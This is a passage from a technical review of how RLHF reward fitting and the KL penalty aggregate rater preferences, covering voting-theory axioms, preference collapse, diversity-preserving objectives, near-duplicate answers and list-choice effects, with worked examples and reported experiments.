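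Ge and colleagues prove that such a failure exists for every usual convex loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Their printed proof gives one group of raters weights that do not produce the stated ranking, but the proof works with other weights. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. The example above avoids the error by making the gain in warmth larger than the loss of detail.

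The harm in the table is negligible. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.002 makes the trained model about 2% more likely to give F than F′, if the reference model gives them equal probability. The violation can be much larger if raters compare some answers far more often than others. Suppose they compare D, E and F with each other very often but rarely compare F with an answer at (−1, 2). Every rater values that answer one unit more than F, but the weights stay near 0.27 and 0, so its reward is about 0.27 lower than F's.

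### Majority labels and the Copeland repair

One remedy is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards. It doesn't restore Pareto optimality, and neither does any other linear method that uses only the majority's preference in each pair.

Linear rewards cannot produce every ranking. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order, so the middle one can never come first. When no linear reward produces the majority ranking, the method must reverse at least one majority preference. That majority may be 51% or 100%, and a method that uses only the direction of each majority treats both cases the same. Ge and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing majorities for which every ranking a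 linear reward can produce reverses a preference that could have been unanimous.

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proposes a method called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It starts with the rankings that a linear reward can produce and discards any that contradict a unanimous preference. Of the answers that come first in at least one remaining ranking, it chooses the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. It then keeps only the rankings with that answer first, chooses second place the same way, and continues down the list. In the example, it returns the three raters' ranking, with F′ above F.

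This method satisfies both requirements. If most raters rank an answer first, so does the method, and the winning answer stays first if a rater moves it up in their ranking. The method requires only which answer the majority prefers in each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, both of which developers could estimate from samples. The number of calculations grows only with the square of the number of answers.

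The method requires at least one linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each rater's ranking comes from a linear reward on the same features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, the method may be unable to fill even first place in the ranking. The method also determines only the order of the rewards, whereas the trained model's behaviour depends on the gaps between them.

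Other voting rules lose properties when their output has to be linear. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes. It never overrides a unanimous preference when it can choose any ranking, but it sometimes does when it can choose only linear ones.

### Would a more flexible reward model help?

Hollender and Kraiczy apply the same framework to written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, instead of people. They treat each principle as a voter whose preferred answer is the one that better satisfies it. Unanimity is more common with three principles than with thousands of people, and overriding it is harder to excuse, because an answer could be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another and still receive a lower reward.

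Hollender and Kraiczy first ask whether a more flexible reward could avoid the problem. In their example, two thirds of the raters care only about one feature and the rest care only about a second. Most of the answers lie on lines where gaining one unit of the first feature means losing two units of the second. The best-fitting reward is minus the sum of the two features, because this sum falls as answers move in the majority's preferred direction. Of the remaining two answers, one is at (0, 0) and the other is slightly higher on both features. Every rater prefers the second, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

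A curved reward function might score the last two answers correctly while keeping the same scores for the rest. To prevent this for polynomials of degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy place d + 1 answers on each of d lines. The only such polynomial that gives every answer its best score is then the simple one that gets the last pair wrong, so both requirements fail. The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers in total, which is eight for quadratic rewards and 112 for rewards of degree ten.

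They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, where the number of answers grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width. For every width of two or more, Pareto optimality can be violated under some finite limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in language models.

These theorems show that no fixed model size ensures that the reward respects unanimity on every dataset, because the dataset can be made large enough after the size is fixed. A given reward model may still respect unanimity on the data it receives. For instance, a linear reward can produce any ranking of the answers if the number of answers is at most the number of features plus one and the answers are in general position (so no three lie on a line, for example).

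### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also keep the reward linear and change the data. The difference between two answers' features has a direction, which determines which raters prefer which answer, and a length, which determines how strongly the pair affects the loss. They prove that if the differences in the compared pairs cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, the fitted reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including preferences about answers that nobody has compared. The proof requires at least two raters with different preference directions.

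A linear reward respects unanimous preferences when its weights are a mixture of the raters' weights, with no negative shares. In the example, every mixture of (1, 1) and (−1, 0) gives warmth at least as much weight as detail, but the fit gives detail 0.26 and warmth 0.02. With uniform data, a rater's loss falls whenever the fitted weights turn towards that rater's weights without changing their overall size. If the fit got a unanimous preference wrong, turning its weights in the preferred direction would bring them closer to every rater's weights and lower every rater's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

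Even when the differences between answers are spread uniformly across directions, unequal lengths can bring the violation back. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder, since real answers vary much more in some respects than in others and a representation may have hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones, but they do not establish how many comparisons would be enough.

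Even with perfectly uniform data, the fitted reward can violate pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should satisfy this requirement. If one group has a share p of the votes and another has the rest, the requirement makes the reward follow the first group entirely when p is just above one half and the second group entirely when p is just below. The reward fitted to uniform data falls between the two groups, which many people would consider fairer.

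### How far real preferences are from a linear reward

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a reward must depart from linearity to rank answers in line with every unanimous and majority preference, by a set margin. They let each answer's reward differ from its linear score by a correction, called slack, and find the smallest total slack that meets this requirement. If the majorities form a cycle, they drop some of the non-unanimous preferences to break it.

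For a single list of m answers and a margin η, the smallest total slack is at most η·⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. That much slack is enough to space the answers η apart without using the features. In the worst case, at least half that amount is necessary.

Slack is specific to particular answers, so it can't help score a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also propose a version that penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong, and they evaluate only the linear part. They test it on 500 questions from the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. A pretrained text encoder turns each statement into 768 features.

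| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These percentages imply that people were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit rarely reversed these unanimous preferences but reversed more than a fifth of the other majorities. The features could have supported a much better match. The minimum total slack was about 0.002, compared with up to 0.02 for ordering the statements by slack alone.

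All the percentages come from the preferences that the methods fitted, so they don't show which reward would agree better with people about new statements. Groups of five can also split 3–2, and a method that reproduces nearly all of these narrow majorities may be fitting accidents of who was in the group.

### When each pair has one label

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, by Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), proposes that preference-based training works so well despite violating these requirements because developers usually collect only one label per pair. It proves that if each pair of answers has exactly one label and the reward model can score every answer freely, the fit satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires a Condorcet winner to receive the highest reward.

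The proof uses the fact that the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count. With one label per pair, every win share is 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda count depends only on how many others it beat, and the Borda and Copeland orders are the same. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner among n answers, it has n − 1 wins and every other answer has at most n − 2, so the fitted reward ranks it first.

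The fit can still reverse a preference on which all the recorded labels agree. If three labels form a cycle, the fit gives all three answers the same reward. But requiring the fit to match every such preference is the overly strict version of the Pareto requirement, which no ranking can satisfy when the labels form a cycle.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", since it comes from saving money on labels. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they recommend keeping only the majority preference, a method they call Copeland RLHF. When rankings are complete and each response can receive any score, this method satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. It also puts A first in the earlier five-rater example. Ge and colleagues prove that the same procedure can override a unanimous preference,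 but their result applies when the reward must be linear, so the two findings are compatible.

The single-label theorem concerns the recorded labels, which can differ from the population's majority preferences. If the population splits 51–49 on a pair, a single label matches the majority only 51% of the time. Suppose one of nine answers beats each of the others with 51% of the population, and a different random rater labels each pair. That answer wins all eight of its comparisons 0.46% of the time, compared with 0.39% if the labels were coin tosses. Even if 90% of people preferred it to each rival, it would win all eight only 43% of the time. Having one rater judge every pair removes most of the cycles, but the fitted reward then reproduces that person's ranking.

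The theorem also assumes that the reward model fits each prompt's labels separately. When similar prompts share a reward model, their pooled labels roughly match the population's preference shares, so the fitted reward again ranks responses by Borda count.

Suppose many prompts resemble the student's late assignment, and each has three answers in styles A, B and C. In the population, 60% rank the styles A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. One random rater labels each pair. A reward model that memorised every label would follow accidental majorities on each prompt. Across all prompts, though, A beats B in 60% of labels, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in all of them. A model that learned to score the styles would therefore put B first, as in the original five-rater fit, even with only one label per pair.

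Taking a majority vote on each pair helps only if there are enough votes. With three random raters per pair, the majority favours A over B 64.8% of the time, and A over C equally often. As shown earlier, A must win more than two thirds of its comparisons to come first, so the model still ranks B higher. With five raters, A wins 68.3% of the time and comes first. If only 51% of the population ranked the styles A, B, C, developers would need more than 450 votes per pair to put A first.

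## Does the KL penalty erase minority preferences even when the reward is right?

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, the possible answers are coffee and tea, and 70% of raters prefer coffee. Even if the reward model reproduces that split exactly, the trained model may suggest tea far less than 30% of the time, or far more. Xiao and colleagues trace this distortion to the KL penalty, and they call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears, preference collapse.

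### Reference odds times reward odds

Training's exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). Dividing coffee's probability by tea's cancels the normalising total:

π(coffee)/π(tea) = [π_ref(coffee)/π_ref(tea)] · e^((r(coffee) − r(tea))/β).

Because the rewards are accurate, e^(r(coffee) − r(tea)) equals the raters' odds, 7 to 3. The trained model's odds are therefore the reference model's odds times (7/3)^(1/β).

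If the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and β is 1, multiplying its 9-to-1 odds by the raters' 7-to-3 odds gives 21 to 1, so the trained model suggests coffee 95% of the time. If the reference model suggests coffee 10% of the time, the odds are 7 to 27, and the trained model suggests coffee 21% of the time. At β = 0.1 the raters' odds grow to about 4,800 to 1, so the trained model almost always suggests coffee with either reference model.

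| β | Reference model: 50% coffee | Reference model: 90% coffee | Reference model: 10% coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 91% | 12% |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.998% | 99.8% |

Xiao and colleagues describe several effects as one algorithmic bias, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

At β = 1, any uneven reference model biases the result, though not always against the minority. With a tea-leaning reference model, the fine-tuned model chooses tea 79% of the time, although only 30% of people prefer it. Adjusting β cannot fix this in general. For the tea-leaning reference model, β ≈ 0.28 restores the 70–30 split. For the coffee-leaning one, no value works, because coffee already has a 90% share under an infinitely strong penalty, and weakening the penalty raises that share. Developers also normally use one β for all prompts,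 so they could not choose a different value for each.

A small β exaggerates the majority preference even when the reference model gives both responses equal probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice. At 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%, and at 0.01, even a 52–48 split becomes about 3,000 to 1. These figures assume that the rewards are on the scale of the raters' true odds. Xiao and colleagues point out that a learned reward may be on the wrong scale, in which case β can act as a correction and do less harm.

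Collapse in the strict sense happens when the reference model gives an answer zero probability, because multiplying zero by any finite factor leaves zero, however much raters like the answer. Real language models give every string some probability, so the practical question is how small is too small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that two answers end up equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the logarithm of their odds under the reference model. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reference model gives a million times less often than its rival needs a reward lead of only 1.38, which corresponds to an 80–20 preference. Strong optimisation can therefore make a rare answer common if most raters prefer it, but it makes a rare answer even rarer if only a minority does.

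Removing the KL penalty would reduce diversity further, because training on reward alone leaves only the highest-scoring answer. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term for lost diversity, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. The penalty fails to preserve minority preferences because developers set it low and because it pulls the model towards the reference model's proportions instead of the raters'.

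### Opinions are not strings of words

Xiao and colleagues offer evidence that very uneven reference odds are common. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared their probabilities. The reference model's share for one answer was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect answer length is the cause, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or pieces of words), so every extra token shrinks it.

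But these odds compare exact wordings, and a minority's opinion can be worded in many ways. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee half the time, always in the same sentence, and tea half the time, in 1,000 equally likely sentences. The coffee sentence is then 1,000 times as probable as any one tea sentence, which looks like collapse. But the probabilities of the tea sentences add up, and if they all earn the same reward, the trained model suggests coffee 70% of the time at β = 1, as the raters would want. The lopsided pairs in the experiment therefore overstate how often opinions disappear. Measuring how often they do would require grouping the answers by the view they express.

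### Would a different penalty help?

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare two models by averaging a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference model's answers. Xiao and colleagues claim that no member of the family removes the bias. They are right, and the reason is short. For an f-divergence penalty, the optimum has the form

π(y) = π_ref(y) · g((r(y) − λ)/β),

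where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards get the same factor g, so their odds stay where the reference model put them. If raters split 50–50 and the reference model is 90–10, the trained model will be 90–10 under any such penalty.

Their own formula, however, leaves out λ. The omission doesn't matter for the ordinary KL penalty, because g is an exponential and λ cancels. For other divergences, the formula gives wrong answers. For example, adding 5 to every reward changes the formula's result, even though it changes neither the raters' preferences nor the true optimum.

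GX-Chen and colleagues keep the constant when they solve the problem for forward KL, which swaps the two models and penalises KL(π_ref || π). The optimum is then β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ above the highest reward. With the coffee rewards, an even reference model and β = 0.1, tea gets 5.6%, compared with 0.02% under the ordinary penalty. With the tea-leaning reference model, it gets 10.5% instead of 0.2%. As β falls, the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially under the ordinary penalty. The choice of divergence therefore matters a good deal at moderate settings, but at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, tea gets only 0.06% even under forward KL.

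Forward KL also allows the fine-tuned model to give probability to an answer that the reference model never gives, because the penalty averages only over the reference model's answers. Only an answer with the highest reward can gain probability this way, so forward KL could restore a missing majority view but never a missing minority one.

### A penalty that matches the reward

Xiao and colleagues then look for a penalty that would reproduce the reward model's proportions, a property they call preference matching. They replace the KL term with an unknown function R of the model's own probability, so that training maximises Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)) over the possible answers. At the optimum, the derivative must be the same for every answer:

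rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = constant.

Matching requires πᵢ to be proportional to e^(rᵢ), which means rᵢ = log πᵢ + constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so integrating and dividing by π yields

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects training, because C₁ adds the same amount whatever the model does and the last term averages to C₂ times the number of answers. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its answers. Under the assumptions behind the closed-form optimum, no other function of π achieves matching. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used entropy bonuses to encourage exploration, tuning the weight for performance, but matching requires a weight of exactly 1.

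In practice, the new penalty badly degraded the text. OPT-1.3B ended with a perplexity of 2,343, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 under the KL penalty, but one of its sample answers repeats the word "thank" hundreds of times.

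Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the enormous number of possible answers and to a reward model that may score meaningless text inaccurately. The number of answers alone would be enough to cause it. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers, nearly all gibberish. Without the reference model to suppress gibberish, an answer with reward r has weight e^r. For one sensible answer to be as likely as all the gibberish combined, its reward would have to be about 108 higher. If raters chose it over gibberish 99.9% of the time, the implied gap would be only about 7.

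Their fix uses the reference model again, this time to decide which penalty each answer gets. Answers with a reference probability above a threshold α get the new penalty, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. They prove that, for any α, the optimum matches the reward model's proportions among the answers above the threshold.

The theorem concerns whole answers, but the experiments probably apply their threshold to each token, as training usually does with the KL penalty. The thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.5, and because probabilities add up to one, at most three whole answers to a prompt could have a probability of 0.3 or more. The proof doesn't show that a token-by-token filter matches preferences between answers.

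Filtering out gibberish still leaves a milder version of the counting problem, because a penalty on exact wordings favours whichever opinion can be worded in more ways. In the drinks example, all 1,001 sentences make sense, so a filter that admits them weights each by its reward alone. The one coffee sentence gets a weight of 7, and each of the 1,000 tea sentences gets 3. The model then suggests tea 99.8% of the time, although 70% of raters prefer coffee.

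### What the tests measured

Xiao and colleagues tested the method by sampling two answers per prompt and comparing the trained model's relative probabilities with the reward model's preference. They measured the mismatch as a KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match. They report improvements of 29% and 41%, at different values of β. The table gives the best threshold for each setting.

| Model and β | Penalty | Divergence from reward model | Entropy | Answer length (tokens) |
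|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | KL | 2.23 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | Conditional matching | 1.57 | 0.79 | 254 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | KL | 1.53 | 0.92 | 131 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | Conditional matching | 1.33 | 0.90 | 256 |
| OPT-1.3B, 1 | KL | 1.17 | 1.84 | 89 |
| OPT-1.3B, 1 | Conditional matching | 0.89 | 1.57 | 241 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | KL | 1.16 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | Conditional matching | 0.68 | 1.71 | 229 |

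The divergence fell in every setting and perplexity stayed close to the ordinary level, but the remaining mismatch is large. A model that treated one of two answers as certain when the reward split them evenly would have a divergence of 0.69, and only one row is below that. Entropy also fell, so a method meant to protect variety reduced it by the paper's own measure. The paper's suggested explanation is that the filter concentrates the model on answers above the threshold. Answers about doubled in length, and several settings averaged almost exactly 256 tokens, which looks like a length limit.

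The target also changed with β, because the experiments divide the learned reward by β before comparing it with the model. At β = 0.1, this sharpens the target: if the learned reward put coffee at 70%, a perfect score would require the model to suggest coffee 99.98% of the time. The 41% improvement on OPT-1.3B is therefore evidence of closer agreement with the scaled reward, but weak evidence about whether the minority kept its share.

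### Controlling diversity separately

The KL penalty combines a term that penalizes answers unlikely under the reference model with a term that rewards entropy. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, weights the first term by β and the second by α. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α)·e^(r(y)/α). Setting α = β gives ordinary KL-penalized training, and setting α = 1 with β = 0 gives Xiao and colleagues' original penalty.

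With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference model still has some influence, but its 9-to-1 odds shrink to about 1.25 to 1. In the drinks example, coffee gets 74% with the coffee-leaning reference model and 65% with the tea-leaning one. Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as proportional representation, which is exact only if the reference model favors neither option.

They trained Mistral-7B, another open model, with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The usual way to get more variety from a finished model is to raise its sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token, but the text quickly degrades. At comparable quality, Soft Preference Learning gave more diverse answers than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures. It also helped on hard school maths problems when the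 model had many attempts, needing 84 to match what DPO achieved with 128. DPO was better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works and is worth repeating.

Quality fell as α rose, so the best settings lay between ordinary training and α = 1. These tests measured variety in wording, viewpoint and problem-solving, so they do not show that any group's opinions appeared in the right proportions.

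### How much variety do newer models lose?

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from 2025, on chat prompts with a reward model and measured the variety of its answers before and after. With GRPO, a common training algorithm, variety in meaning fell about 12%, from 0.220 to 0.193, but variety in word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, with a standard error of about 0.25. On this evidence, the loss of variety is modest and depends on the measure.

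Their other language-model experiment shows a much bigger loss. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Equal rewards should leave the odds between the two answers unchanged for any β. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. Most chose 1, which the starting model preferred, and the others chose 2. The optimum cannot explain the runs that chose 2, so the training process must lose variety that the objective would have kept. This task used a reward that a program can check, and the results could differ with rater preferences.

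A stronger KL penalty helps preserve variety but lowers accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling during training without a penalty, and that adding one preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. In maths training, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising the KL weight β to 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

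GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose MARA, which adjusts the rewards of answers above a quality threshold to exactly cancel the reference model's preferences among them. With MARA, many runs in the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often, and on the chat task the version with forward KL raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.62. But MARA aims for equal shares, so if coffee and tea both passed the threshold, each would get 50% whether raters were split 70–30 or 95–5.

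All of these experiments used open models with at most 7 billion parameters, so they do not settle how much variety the largest commercial models lose.

### Is the reference model a bias or a prior?

Calling the 95% figure a bias assumes that 70% was the right answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule, in which the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds times the strength of the evidence. The reference model is the prior and e^(r/β) is the evidence. On this reading, a model that starts at 9 to 1 and receives evidence of 7 to 3 should end at 21 to 1, or about 95%, because it would be a mistake to ignore the prior.

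This is persuasive for fluency, where the reference model contains far more information than the reward model, as OPT-1.3B's collapse into gibberish illustrates. It is weaker for opinions. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 70% of the time because 70% of people who write about drinks prefer it, and the raters come from the same population. Multiplying the two 70/30 splits and renormalizing gives coffee 84%, which counts one population's taste twice. Xiao and colleagues object, more simply, that the reference model has not yet been aligned with anyone's preferences, so its proportions should have no special authority.

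The Bayesian reading does not justify a small β by itself either. Setting β = 0.1 raises the reward's 7-to-3 odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent sources had each reported those odds. Defending that setting requires a reason to trust the reward that much.

### Should answers follow the votes?

For factual questions, proportional answers make little sense. A preference-matching model gives a wrong answer as often as raters prefer it, whereas a sharpened model almost never repeats a minority's mistake. Slocum and colleagues make a related point about HH-RLHF, where raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement was probably noise. When disagreement is noise, favouring the majority cancels individual mistakes. This fails badly when most raters share a misconception, but matching would also give the misconception most of the time.

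Xiao and colleagues accept this, and call for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. Their penalty cannot distinguish these prompts from others, so developers would have to sort prompts first. Many questions involve both fact and opinion, as when a user asks whether a policy reduces poverty and whether it is worth the cost.

The case for proportional answers is better for opinions, but still incomplete. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. At β = 0.1, with an even reference model, the trained model would recommend the minimum wage over 99.99% of the time. They worry that this could reinforce the dominant view, given how widely people now use these models.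 Answering in proportion to the survey would remove that pressure across millions of conversations, but each user would still get one recommendation, and one in ten would hear only the case for lower taxes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a single reply that lists several answers. This would serve that user better, even though a model that gave the same list every time would have no diversity of output.

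Matching also reproduces the reward model's mistakes. In the earlier five-rater example, the matched model answers B more often than A, although most raters rank A first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues have since proposed a further requirement, group preference matching, for preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. It requires fairness between subgroups, and they prove that RLHF does not meet it. Their claim that RLHF satisfies preference matching seems to contradict the 2024 result, but it mainly concerns fitting the reward model and leaves the KL penalty aside.

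## What goes wrong when a rater does not choose by the Bradley–Terry rule?

The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that the probability of one person's choice is the logistic function σ of the difference between two fixed rewards. Hidden context can make one person's choices vary, as it does a group's, but even a rater with settled values may choose in ways the formula cannot describe.

### What each departure does to the order

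The table gives an example of each kind of departure. The percentages show how often one rater would make each choice if asked many times. The fit uses every pair equally often and gives each answer its own score, so it ranks the answers by Borda count.

| Departure | The rater's choices | Rater's order | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different curve | A over B 84%, B over C 84%, A over C 98% | A, B, C | A, B, C |
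| Larger errors on some answers | A over B 54%, A over C 69%, B over C 87% | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Similar answers | A′ over A 95%, A over C 55%, A′ over C 56% | A′, A, C | A′, C, A |
| Near-certain choices | A over B, B over C and A over C, always | A, B, C | A, B, C, with unlimited gaps |
| Cyclic choices | B over A, C over B and A over C, always | None | All equal |

The rater in the first row makes normally distributed errors instead of Gumbel ones, as in Louis Thurstone's model. As shown earlier, the fit still ranks the answers correctly when the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, but it can get the order wrong if raters compare only some of the pairs. Suppose the rater values A at 2, B at 2.1, D at 1.05 and C at 0, and compares only A with C, B with D, and D with C. A beats C 97.7% of the time, which the fit converts to a gap of 3.76. B beats D 85.3%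 of the time, and D beats C equally often, so the fit puts B above C by two gaps of 1.76, or 3.52 in total. The fit therefore ranks A above B, although the rater values B more.

In the second row, the rater values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, but judges A much less reliably, as might happen with a long technical answer. The rater's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Large errors pull A's results towards 50% against any opponent, so A beats C less often than B does. The mean-and-variance reward model described earlier suits this case.

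In the third row, A′ is a copy of A with a small correction. The rater notices the correction at once but finds it hard to compare either version with C, which is a different kind of answer. Because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors on A and A′ are independent, fitting it to the 95% gives a large difference in value between them, which pushes A below C.

A rater can make cyclic choices by paying attention to different features in different comparisons, as *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) shows. Suppose A is the most accurate and longest answer, C is the least accurate and shortest, and B is in between. A rater who prefers the shorter answer unless the difference in accuracy is large will choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This rater applies the same rule every time, unlike one without stable preferences. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic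 Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both assume one underlying ranking of all the items, and proposes a model without that assumption.

### Near-duplicate answers

Adding a copy of an answer can change how the fit ranks the other answers, even if the raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose five raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A's win shares against the other two answers add up to 10/7 and B's to 9/7, so the fit puts A first. If we add an exact copy of C, A's total rises to 15/7 and B's to 16/7, because all seven raters prefer B to the copy and only five prefer A to it. The fit then puts B first. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the trained model's probability of giving answer A falls from 91% to 13%.

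One rater whose choices varied in the same proportions would produce the same result. Copies cause trouble only when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, because otherwise the existing scores already predict every comparison with the copy. Copies don't affect Nash learning either, since A still beats every other answer by majority. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, adding a third option switched an RLHF-trained model from one of the first two options to the other, while the equilibrium stayed almost the same.

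Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if the change in every reward from adding an answer shrinks to zero as that answer approaches an existing one. They prove that the usual fit with a small penalty on large rewards is not robust in this sense, but a reweighted fit is. The reweighted fit treats answers as points in a space and weights each one by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

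For example, answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer at (0.9, 1), a near-copy of the last one, changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395, and the original's weight falls to 0.025.

In the seven-rater example, A comes first whenever C and its copies have less than 3/7 of the total weight. An unweighted fit gives C a third of the weight before the copying, and gives C and its copies half afterwards. If the three original answers have equal weights, the reweighted fit keeps the combined share of C and its copies at a third, so A stays in first place.

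But the result now depends on how developers define the space of possible answers. A strange answer far from all the others gets a large weight, even if no model would ever give it. The proof also assumes that raters value nearby answers almost equally, but adding "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while barely moving its position.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the reweighted fit on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art after the researchers added near-copies of descriptions. The reweighted fit gave similar rewards with and without the copies. The researchers built this case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often it arises in practice.

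### Choosing from a list

Developers sometimes ask raters to pick the best of several answers. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to such lists by giving each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities does not depend on what else is on the list. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition has the same name, but this one concerns a single person's choices.

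*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely choices, the formula gives each 50%. Adding "feline" as a third option reduces each to a third, although a synonym for "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog".

The same mistake can make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a rater wants an answer of kind A 60% of the time and kind B 40% of the time, and the list contains two A answers and one B answer. The rater picks each A answer 30% of the time and the B answer 40% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B, the less popular kind, by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

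Xu and colleagues derive a general condition for this failure. Suppose a model samples m answers independently, and a share ζ of its answers are of the popular kind. With unlimited data, the fit favours the unpopular kind if the popular kind's support is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^m) / (1 − ζ^m − (1 − ζ)^m).

F(ζ) is the average share of popular answers in lists that contain both popular and unpopular ones, where ζ is the probability that the reference model gives a popular answer. For pairs, F(ζ) is always one half, so the majority's choice gets the higher reward. For lists of four with ζ = 0.8, it is 66%, so popular answers get the lower reward if only 60% of raters prefer them. With lists longer than two, this failure is therefore more likely when the reference model already tends to give the answers most raters want.

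They also prove that the trained model eventually produces only the unpopular kind. But their objective multiplies the reward by the number of labels, so the KL penalty becomes negligible as the data grow. With the usual objective, the gap of 0.29 multiplies the odds in favour of the unpopular kind by 1.3 at β = 1 and by about 18 at β = 0.1.

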